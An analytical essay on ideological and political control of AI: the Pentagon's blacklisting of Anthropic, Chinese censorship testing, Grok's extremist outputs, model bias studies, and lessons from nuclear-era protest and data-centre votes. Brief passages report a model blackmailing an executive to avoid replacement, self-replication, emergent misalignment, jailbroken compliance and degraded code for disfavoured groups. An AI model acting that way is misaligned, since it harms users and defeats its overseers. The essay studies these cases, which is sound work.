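Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that the government lets companies assess themselves and has not reviewed its existing contracts. Hickok's organisation and others had complained about Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok had claimed that South Africa was committing "white genocide" and had repeated Holocaust deniers' talking points. A White House official had told the Senate that companies selling untruthful models would face "pretty harsh" consequences. By March 2026, Grok had faced none and was available on a Pentagon platform used by more than three million people.

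The order is ordinary politics, since a government may decide what it buys. Its enforcement is more worrying. A neutrality rule that is never enforced against a political ally's product would be a loyalty test, but the administration may be lax with everyone.

### A safety institute without "safety"

The US AI Safety Institute tests advanced AI models. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. A few months earlier, Wired had reported that new instructions to the institute's outside partners dropped the terms "AI safety" and "AI fairness" and included a request to reduce "ideological bias".

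The institute's new name matters less than whether it can still find problems and publish them. Its staff continue to test whether models can help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes AI development as a race, but it also calls for research into how models work and how to control them. However, it calls for removing references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from the government's guide to managing AI risks. AI can produce misinformation in large amounts, so the choice of which risks to include in the guide was political in this case.

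Wired also found a possible case of suppression. In October 2024, researchers at a government-backed exercise discovered 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave. The government finished a report on the exercise but did not publish it. People familiar with the matter told Wired that officials held back several AI documents because they feared a clash with the incoming Trump administration. If so, officials appointed under President Biden suppressed the findings before anyone told them to. This suggests that fear of a movement can lead to suppression before the movement takes office, without an order that journalists could find.

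### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. The terms under which the Pentagon used Claude forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the bans on those two uses.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he threatened either to name it a supply-chain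 risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that these threats treated the company as both essential and a danger to national security.

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth accused it of putting "Silicon Valley ideology" above American lives. He barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence, and promised to move to "a better and more patriotic service".

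The Pentagon has a better case against Anthropic than its insults suggest. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic proposed at a December meeting that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to its limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump's agenda. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that the military can't plan reliably if a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

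Lin found little evidence of a danger specific to Anthropic. The company cannot see the military's prompts, and it cannot change or switch off a model that the Pentagon has installed. The Pentagon also tests each new model before using it. In a four-page memo, Michael listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had risen. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" in their contract talks. In August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its opinions.

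In September an appeals court in Washington reached the opposite conclusion by two votes to one, in a case about a separate designation under another law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and worried that "overly constrained" models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. That could happen without any interference from Anthropic, if Claude's training led it to refuse an order. But any company's model might refuse one, and the government had conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than other models whose workings nobody fully understands.

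| Government action | Court decision | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Designation under a 2010 defence procurement law | Struck down in California, 27 August | A government appeal against an earlier order in the case |
| Trump's ban for all agencies, and Hegseth's ban for contractors | Blocked or struck down in California, 27 August | The same appeal |
| Designation under a 2018 supply-chain law | Upheld in Washington, 25 September | Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full court |

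So the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its supply chain, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business. As of 20 November, the full court in Washington had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to do so, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

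The Pentagon's attempt to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor looks much more like a loyalty test than an ordinary change of suppliers, because public criticism was among the reasons and patriotism was a selling point for Anthropic's replacement. The attempt failed in part because Anthropic could sue. It also had help in court that Soviet geneticists did not. Retired officers, 149 former judges and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs on its side, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But even a limited war can make judges more reluctant to restrain a government. In April the Washington court declined to suspend the designation while it heard the case, partly because it did not want to manage the military's AI purchases "during an active military conflict".

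The government also made exceptions when it needed results. In April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model that is good at finding security flaws, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. These exceptions resemble the protected enclaves of Soviet physics, except that officials were protecting access to a product rather than a group of scientists. The administration was not fully united on the company. In September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

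Anthropic has estimated its lost business in the billions of dollars. It argues that the Washington ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If other developers conclude that they could be punished too, they may stop limiting dangerous uses, whatever their engineers think of their models' reliability.

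### Core socialist values

China openly requires AI to follow Communist Party doctrine. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values", the Party's list of twelve ideals, which includes patriotism, harmony, democracy and freedom. The same rules forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or harms national unity.

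A technical standard from 2024 describes how companies should test for this. A company writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including subversion, discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. It tries at least 1,000 of them on the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. It also writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse 95 per cent of those it is asked. A third set of at least 500 covers subjects such as China's political system, history and culture. The model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of these, so a company can't pass by making it refuse every question about China. In 2024 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator was also doing its own testing, putting batches of questions to models from ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies.

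By any reasonable definition, this is capture of what AI systems may say. It is less clear whether the capture extends to AI research. The rules exempt systems that companies develop but don't offer to the public, so the government has left most of the underlying science alone. Private entrepreneurs run the leading laboratories, and there is little evidence that they choose engineers for their loyalty to the party. Chinese researchers also publish alarming results about Chinese models. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that a model from Alibaba, given suitable software tools, had made a working copy of itself in nine out of ten trials. But nobody could publish an equally frank study in China of how censorship affects these models.

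Chinese officials do take loss of control seriously, at least in writing. In September 2024 the committee behind the testing standard published an AI safety framework that listed AI escaping human control as a danger, and it issued an expanded version a year later. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the party's leadership that AI brought unprecedented risks, and called for early-warning and emergency-response systems.

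The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and officials use it for political content as well as for dangerous machines. A company with a small safety team may spend most of its time on the part the regulator tests before release. In 2025 the renamed American institute found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. The institute belongs to a rival government, and DeepSeek might have neglected these safeguards even if it hadn't had to censor its model. Still, carefully controlling a model's political statements evidently doesn't make the model hard to misuse.

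### Grok's sixteen hours

A company's owner can impose a doctrine without help from the state. In June 2025 Musk complained that Grok relied on biased sources, and said xAI would use it to rewrite all human knowledge and then retrain it on the result. In early July the company instructed Grok to assume that the media were biased and not to avoid well-supported claims that were politically incorrect.

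On 8 July Grok praised Hitler on Musk's social network, X, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed a software change, active for sixteen hours, that had restored old instructions. These told Grok not to worry about offending people who were politically correct and to match the tone of the posts it was answering, including some from extremists. xAI apologised and removed the instructions. Six days after the Hitler posts, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

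The New York Times put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half the questions and to the left on about a third. This suggests that xAI was steering Grok's politics without much control over the result. No mass movement was behind this, and people who dislike Grok's politics can use another chatbot. But if a movement's leader owned the most capable AI, he could change its answers for everyone in an afternoon, and he might not foresee all the effects.

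### Is Anthropic ideological too?

Anthropic's critics say it has a doctrine of its own. In an October 2024 essay, Amodei proposed that democracies build a decisive lead in AI over autocracies, then offer other countries a share of the benefits in exchange for cooperation. The physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns against racing to superintelligence, replied that nobody knows how to control such systems, so winning the race would only mean that democracies lost control of them first. The physicist Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025 and said the company's hostile statements about China were a large part of the reason, although he thought most of his colleagues also disagreed with them.

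Dividing the world into democracies and autocracies is an ideology in the ordinary sense, and it supports the chip export controls that Anthropic wants. The dispute with the Pentagon exposed a weakness in this ideology, because the government that Amodei wanted to have the strongest AI then demanded that Anthropic drop its limit on mass surveillance. Amodei had partly anticipated this in January 2026, when he called for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies".

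There is little evidence that this ideology has captured the company's research. Yao left voluntarily and criticised Anthropic in public. The company has published embarrassing findings, including a 2025 experiment in which Claude, facing replacement in a fictional office, usually tried to blackmail an executive. Anthropic does train Claude to follow a statement of values, but anyone can read it. Better evidence would be researchers who, fearing for their careers, stopped arguing that China might cooperate on safety, though that would be hard for outsiders to see.

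### Do models share their makers' politics?

Maarten Buyl and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024, later expanded). They asked 19 models to describe nearly 4,000 political figures in each of the UN's six official languages, then had each model judge how favourable its own descriptions were. This avoids asking models directly for their opinions, which companies often train them not to give.

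The models' judgements varied with where their developers were based and with the language of the question. In an earlier version of the study, models were more favourable to the Hong Kong democracy activists Jimmy Lai and Nathan Law in English, and to Lei Feng, a soldier whom the Chinese Communist Party promotes as a role model, in Chinese. American models also differed from one another, mostly over progressive values.

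But these results can't show that anyone intended the differences. If a company collects its training text mostly from one country, its model may pick up that country's views without any instruction. The same model answered differently in English and Chinese, which suggests that this happens.

Hannah Waight and colleagues found text matching Chinese state media in about 1.6 per cent of the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a large public collection of training data. When they gave a small open model extra training on such text, its answers became more favourable to the Chinese government. They also compared 37 countries and found that, where press freedom was low, commercial models tended to give more favourable answers about the government in the country's own language. A state that controls its newspapers can therefore influence AI built by its rivals, even without intending to.

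Some governments may be deliberately trying to influence what chatbots say. In 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of websites about a third of the time. A later academic study put the figure at 5 per cent and suggested that the chatbots mostly used the network's articles when there was little else on a subject, a gap that reliable news sites could fill. Neither figure is evidence that the companies behind the chatbots have been ideologically captured, because a chatbot can repeat doctrine without its developers having made it do so.

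### Why politics might spoil computer code

In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that politically sensitive words in a request could make DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, write less secure software. Its researchers combined 50 programming tasks with 121 variations in details such as who the customer was, and ran each combination five times. Serious security flaws appeared in 19 per cent of the programs when the request contained no such words, and in 27.2 per cent when it said the program was for an industrial control system based in Tibet.

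That difference may be due to chance. If CrowdStrike spread its runs evenly across the 121 variations, each had only 250, and chance alone could produce a gap of about this size in one or two of them. Chance is less likely to explain why the model refused 45 per cent of requests for code on behalf of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. The model often planned a full answer in its reasoning before refusing. CrowdStrike ran the model on its own computers, so the refusals came from its training, not from a filter in DeepSeek's app.

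CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately taught its model to write bad code for Tibetans. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in many others. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in early 2025, when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. When they then asked the model about subjects unrelated to programming, it sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous advice or said that AI should enslave humanity. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on a chosen set of questions, while the original GPT-4o never did.

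The misalignment depended on the apparent purpose of the code. When Betley and colleagues changed the examples so that the user asked for the same insecure code to teach a class, the model did not become misaligned. The model trained on the original examples seems to have learned that it was the kind of assistant that harms people. OpenAI researchers later found a pattern inside a model misaligned in this way that resembled a "toxic persona". They could largely reverse the damage with a few hundred good examples.

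Something similar may have happened to DeepSeek's model in the other direction. Training it to describe Falun Gong or Tibetan independence as hostile could have taught it to treat people connected with them as enemies who deserve worse service. If so, political training could make an AI system unreliable in ways its makers are unlikely to test, such as how well it writes code for Tibetans. The same could happen to an American model trained to treat a group of people with contempt.

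Nobody has shown that political training made R1's code worse. Betley and colleagues found that training a model on insecure code led it to express harmful opinions, but training a model on political opinions might not make its code worse. R1 might instead have learned from web pages where code connected with Tibet happened to be poor, or it might have partly learned to refuse such requests and so gave weaker answers to the ones it accepted. R1 is also an old model by now, and newer ones may behave differently.

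In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions about subjects censored in China. Researchers could learn more at fairly low cost by repeating CrowdStrike's tasks on both versions, with many more runs of each. If only the original wrote worse code for Tibetans, political training would be the likely cause. If both did, the cause might lie in R1's initial training data, or Perplexity might have changed the model's answers about Tibet without changing the code it writes for Tibetans.

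## Can mass opposition restrain AI?

For about forty years, millions of people tried to stop governments from testing and building nuclear weapons. Their campaign is the best historical test of whether a movement can restrain a dangerous technology, because governments developed the weapons in secret and rival states badly wanted them. The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *Confronting the Bomb* (2009), gives the campaigners much of the credit for curbing the arms race and preventing nuclear war. Other scholars think governments signed the arms control treaties that suited them.

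### Fallout and the 1963 test ban

After the Castle Bravo test sickened a Japanese fishing crew in 1954, about 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against hydrogen bombs. Volunteers in St. Louis collected baby teeth, and scientists found that they contained strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests that the body absorbs like calcium. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations an appeal from more than 9,000 scientists.

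Wittner looked for the effect of all this in officials' papers. He quotes President Eisenhower saying in 1958 that world opinion was in many ways more powerful than the new hydrogen bombs in compelling the United States to act. Late that year the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated, though the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. After the Cuban missile crisis, Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who had helped found the main American campaign against testing, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev. In August 1963 the three governments banned tests in the air, in space and under water.

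In *A Constructed Peace* (1999), the historian Marc Trachtenberg treats the 1963 nuclear test ban as part of a settlement between the superpowers over Germany, which neither wanted to have nuclear weapons. Washington also hoped the ban would hold back China's nuclear program. On this account, the protesters were demanding a ban that both governments were already moving toward.

The terms of the treaty suggest that both accounts are partly right. It ended most of the fallout people were protesting, but it allowed underground tests, and the United States carried out about twice as many tests after the treaty as before. Protest seems to have influenced which harm the governments dealt with, while their own interests decided how much weapons development they gave up. The movement then shrank, because most people had joined it because of fallout.

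### The freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, proposed a freeze in which both superpowers would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. As many as a million people marched in New York in June 1982, and that autumn voters in nine of the ten states with a freeze on the ballot approved it. Reagan opposed the freeze, and in 1984 he won 49 states against a candidate who supported it. Huge demonstrations in Western Europe also failed to stop the United States from deploying new missiles there in 1983.

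Four years later, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to destroy the whole class of missiles that the Europeans had marched against, 2,692 in all. Reagan had proposed this "zero option" in 1981, when European governments were under heavy pressure from protesters. Some of his officials liked it because they expected Moscow to refuse. So the protests may have helped prompt an offer that a later Soviet leader accepted.

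Gorbachev's acceptance is harder to explain, since no mass movement could threaten him at the polls. Scholars who stress power cite the failing Soviet economy. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), instead traces how Soviet and Western scientists who knew each other brought ideas about arms control to the Soviet leadership. In 1986, for example, American scientists set up instruments near the main Soviet test site to show that outsiders could verify a test ban. Jeffrey Knopf (1998) studied the American side and found that protest helped bring reluctant presidents to the negotiating table. But American protest could not produce a Soviet leader willing to negotiate.

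### Missiles in the suburbs

A smaller episode more closely resembles the politics of AI in 2026. In 1967 the American government announced a system of nuclear-tipped missiles that would shoot down incoming missiles from bases near large cities. People around Boston, Chicago and Seattle did not want nuclear warheads near their homes. Many had no strong opinion about the arms race, but their opposition gave a lot of political weight to scientists who thought the system would make it worse.

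In 1969 President Nixon moved the planned bases to remote missile fields. But the system had also lost its easy majority in Congress, and in 1972 a treaty with Moscow limited each side to two sites. The United States finished one, in North Dakota, and closed it within months. Cost and doubts about whether the system would work also mattered, but local opposition did more than relocate the project. It helped bring about a limit that the opponents, whose complaint was narrow and local, had never asked for.

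### The cost of opposing nuclear power

Many of the same campaigners also opposed nuclear power, and their success may have killed people. When Germany closed reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident, coal and gas plants replaced much of the lost power. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the extra air pollution caused about 1,100 deaths a year. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths worldwide by 2009, mostly by replacing coal.

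Defenders of the movement answer that economics did more than protest to stop reactors from being built. American orders for new reactors had collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, as demand for electricity slowed and construction costs rose. Critics reply that some of those costs came from delays and rules that protesters had demanded. Some of the rules presumably made reactors safer, as a comparison with Chernobyl suggests. How much blame the movement deserves is therefore unsettled. But closing power stations did not reduce the number of nuclear warheads, and an AI movement could make the same mistake if it blocked medical uses of AI while laboratories went on training more capable models.

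### A coalition without a doctrine

Forecasts of AI catastrophe often leave out opposition. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises scenarios in which society moves towards disaster while hardly anyone resists. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. For example, a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank. The expectation of very powerful AI could therefore cause political upheaval before anyone builds it.

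On 15 September 2026 the Future of Life Institute held the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, which several hundred people attended. Its speakers included Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump and a leading voice of the nationalist right. Sanders said that regulating AI was "as American as apple pie", and Bannon said that citizens would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs".

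Sanders and Bannon disagreed about China. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI development, while Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to regulation at home. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bannon also thought Congress was too slow and called for executive action, whereas Sanders was preparing a bill with Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause the next day.

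A quarantine would damage the trust that a treaty needs. So the coalition could help pass domestic rules, such as outside testing, but it might break up over the international agreement that a lasting pause would probably require. It also isn't yet a mass ideological movement as defined here, because its members share an opponent but have no common account of how society should be.

The wider public is less divided. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026), a poll from autumn 2026, found that about eight in ten American adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. Slightly under half thought it highly important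 for the government to compete with China.

That last figure counts against the view that a nationalist public is driving the AI race. Concern about China had led Trump to resist calls to slow down, and 67 per cent of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI. But it is easy to tell a pollster that something is important, and the pollsters did not ask whether people would still want a slowdown if it let China take the lead.

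### Forty-one local votes

Opponents have won most clearly against data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. An early version of Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed five votes for the year. On 3 November alone, there were 41 local measures in ten states. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters chose restriction in all but one, rejecting extra reviews of industrial projects in Harwood, North Dakota.

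In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) reports that 77 per cent of voters sided against data centres in local ballot measures, and that citizens, not officials, had started more than half of these. Ohio had 21 of all the measures. Granville, Urbana and three other places banned data centres outright, while Sunbury and three more banned those using over 25 megawatts. A Wisconsin measure requires voters to approve any development costing more than $450 million. Some of the Illinois and New Jersey votes were only advisory, so the result was less sweeping than Mahoney's description of bans or halts almost everywhere.

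Opposition crosses party lines. In Michigan's primaries, data centre critics won in both parties, according to Inside Climate News' *Michigan Voters Just Sent a Resounding Message About Data Centers*. The industry's money did not seem to help much. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes a network that spent millions on the midterms with little success. The network includes Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Ruddock adds that voters were also worried about prices and government corruption, so the critics' victories don't measure feeling about AI alone.

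### What would satisfy them?

An organiser in northern Florida told Mahoney that utility bills and data centres came up at almost every door. In *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, Betz (2026) also lists electricity costs and local control among voters' concerns. Opposition based on these concerns could stop a project without making any AI system safer, and companies could often address them without slowing down.

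| Motive | What a company or government could offer | Would this make frontier AI safer? |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity bills | Developers pay for their own power | No |
| Water, noise and land | Better cooling, or another site | No |
| Jobs | Compensation, or limits on automation | Only if the limits slow development |
| Children | Age checks and limits on companion chatbots | A little, by making companies answerable for harm |
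| Extinction | Outside testing, or a verified pause | Yes, if the rules work |

Only the last group has a direct reason to care how a laboratory tests an unreleased model, but its claim is also the one other opponents are most likely to reject. Maréchal regards belief in imminent superintelligence as cult-like. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, doesn't think AI will exterminate humanity, but suspects the idea may help the movement against the big technology companies.

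Fear of extinction can also discredit a movement. Amodei (2026) argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible people became the most prominent, and their quasi-religious language and extreme demands made a backlash inevitable. Amodei runs an AI company, so he benefits if a movement's demands are moderate. Despite the backlash, public alarm returned in September 2026, when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned.

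People with motives other than AI safety have already protected safety rules. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop the states from regulating AI for ten years. Child safety campaigners, musicians, state officials and Bannon objected, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. Two months later California passed SB 53, a milder successor to the bill its governor had vetoed in 2024. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Many of the people who defended the states' right to pass such a law cared mostly about children or musicians' voices, just as suburban residents in 1969 had cared about their own neighbourhoods.

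### Delay or displacement?

Nobody seems to have measured any effect of the protests on the training of frontier models. The laws and votes give several reasons to think the effect has been small so far.

In April, Port Washington, Wisconsin, held the country's first anti-data-centre referendum, according to Katzenberger (2026) in *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*. Voters approved restrictions on future projects by about two to one, but a 1.3-gigawatt site for Oracle and OpenAI, due to open in 2028, was already under construction there. The site is 52 times the size at which Sunbury's ban begins. The votes also do not affect the more than 200 data centres already running in Ohio.

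Developers can also build elsewhere. In a made-up example, a company's computing power doubles every year. Protesters block a fifth of its new capacity, and the company builds that fifth at another site six months late. Its total computing power stays about 6 per cent below plan, which puts it only a month behind. If it can't find another site, it falls almost four months behind. A company short of computing power might also limit its customers' use before it cuts back on training its next model.

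Wider bans would matter more. Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026) found that in April at least 11 states were considering a pause on data center construction, and Georgia and Maine have since elected governors who called for one. If enough states joined in, electricity and land could limit AI development in the United States. Some of it might then move abroad. The United Arab Emirates agreed in 2025, before these protests, to host a large site for OpenAI because it had money and energy to offer. Moving the most capable systems to an autocracy could make theft or misuse more likely, so successful local opposition might raise the overall risk even while slowing AI.

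The votes may still affect national politics, as the missile protests did. A politician who has seen data centres voted down in both parties' towns has less reason to fear voting for outside testing of AI. Researchers could test this by comparing how legislators from districts with and without a contested data centre vote on AI safety bills. The districts would need to be otherwise similar, because developers prefer places with cheap land and power, where politics may already differ from elsewhere.

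### Asking to be slowed down

In 2026 many people who build AI are asking for limits on it, whereas nuclear protesters rarely had the support of the people who built the bombs. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building its successors. Such tools could let each side check that the other is keeping to an AI agreement, as earthquake detectors did for nuclear test bans.

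Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he proposed a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

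David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called this "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable, because AI companies have often used the China argument to ask for what they wanted. Small developers would also be less able than Anthropic to afford outside evaluators. But a rule that covered only the most capable models would exempt most small developers, and the waiting period would burden the leading companies most. If the rules never delayed an Anthropic model but kept smaller rivals out of the market, that would be good evidence for Sacks's view.

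An American company that observed the waiting period alone would also lose some of its lead over Chinese laboratories. Epoch AI put China's average lag at seven months, and two 90-day waits would use up about six of them if Chinese laboratories kept their own pace. The lead would shrink less if those laboratories depend heavily on copying American models, because a slower leader would slow them too. Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much they depend on copying. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, each country's willingness to wait depends on what it expects the other to do, so the employees' request for ways to check compliance may matter more than the exact length of the wait.

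Lovely (2026) raises a different objection in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*. Amodei says legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. Lovely answers that nobody voted for an effort to replace human workers with machines, and that people wouldn't if given the chance. Amodei's plan would let elected officials decide how fast to proceed, while a movement like the one Lovely wants would first ask whether to proceed at all, a question companies have little reason to put to a vote.

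Governments have been vaguer. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will hold the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, and will use it to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law.

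Unlike the votes in Ohio, the proposed compact would involve both leading AI powers. But it has no waiting period or power to stop a training run, and Washington might accept only wording that requires nothing of it. The test ban succeeded with a short list of forbidden acts that instruments could detect, whereas inspectors do not yet have a way to measure "human control".

### From anger to domination

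Matthew Botvinick, a researcher at Yale and Anthropic, fears that populist anger over AI could do worse than fail to restrain it, by bringing to power people who would use AI for absolute domination. He makes this argument in a personal capacity in *Le populisme IA et la spirale hyperautoritaire* (2026), an essay published by the French journal Le Grand Continent on 2 December. He is glad that Americans have woken up to the dangers, and wants a federal law to stop companies from competing to be the least safe. But he thinks much of the debate has turned into plain indignation at data centres and AI executives. He hears both Sanders and Bannon claim that a few corrupt oligarchs have captured the government and impose their will on "real Americans".

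For that to happen, anger would have to crowd out the demand for safety rules. Voters would then have to elect leaders who promised to break the oligarchs' power, and those leaders would have to take over AI instead of limiting it. Courts and legislatures would also have to fail to stop them.

Some evidence supports the first step. People have voted on buildings because those were on the ballot, and hardly anyone has voted on how laboratories test their models. Yet eight in ten tell pollsters they want AI under human control, so demand for safety hasn't disappeared. It may lack a simple proposal to vote for, like the freeze campaign's.

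Angry voters elected people in November, but the winners Ruddock describes mostly wanted to pause construction or end tax breaks. They don't look much like aspiring tyrants. Governors and senators also can't take over a laboratory, so a presidential election would be a more serious test.

Leaders have done different things with a hated power after they win. In April 1917 Lenin called for the abolition of the police, and by December his government had founded its own secret police. American reformers who attacked the railway and oil barons a few years earlier left behind antitrust laws and the direct election of senators. The outcomes differed partly because of doctrine and partly because of the institutions each group inherited. Bannon's preference for executive action over legislation is the best current evidence for Botvinick's fear, because a president who makes rules alone keeps control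 of them.

Populists weaken institutions more often than other politicians. Jordan Kyle and Yascha Mounk (2018) found that 23 per cent of populist governments seriously damaged democracy, against 6 per cent of other elected governments. Most populist governments did not, but a rate almost four times as high is alarming if one failure could become permanent. The figures come from countries where a ruler still needed soldiers and officials to obey, and a ruler with capable AI might need fewer of them.

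Botvinick's argument also has to be compared with what would happen if people stayed calm. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a small but serious risk that, even without mass anger, human-level AI would concentrate the world economy so much that democratic institutions broke down. Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) argues that large AI companies and populist politicians are drawing together because both dislike institutional limits. If so, an alliance between them may be the greater danger, and public anger at the companies could make that alliance harder to form.

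A populist leader could also attack some AI companies and favour others. The Trump administration denounced Anthropic as "woke" and kept Grok on a Pentagon platform, without help from a mass movement against AI. Botvinick's warning is most useful to people who want restraint here, because a law that let the government block dangerous training, as Amodei proposes, would also let a president punish a disfavoured laboratory. The law would be safer if an independent body made the decision, published its technical reasons and had to defend them in court, and if the same limits applied to the government's own systems.
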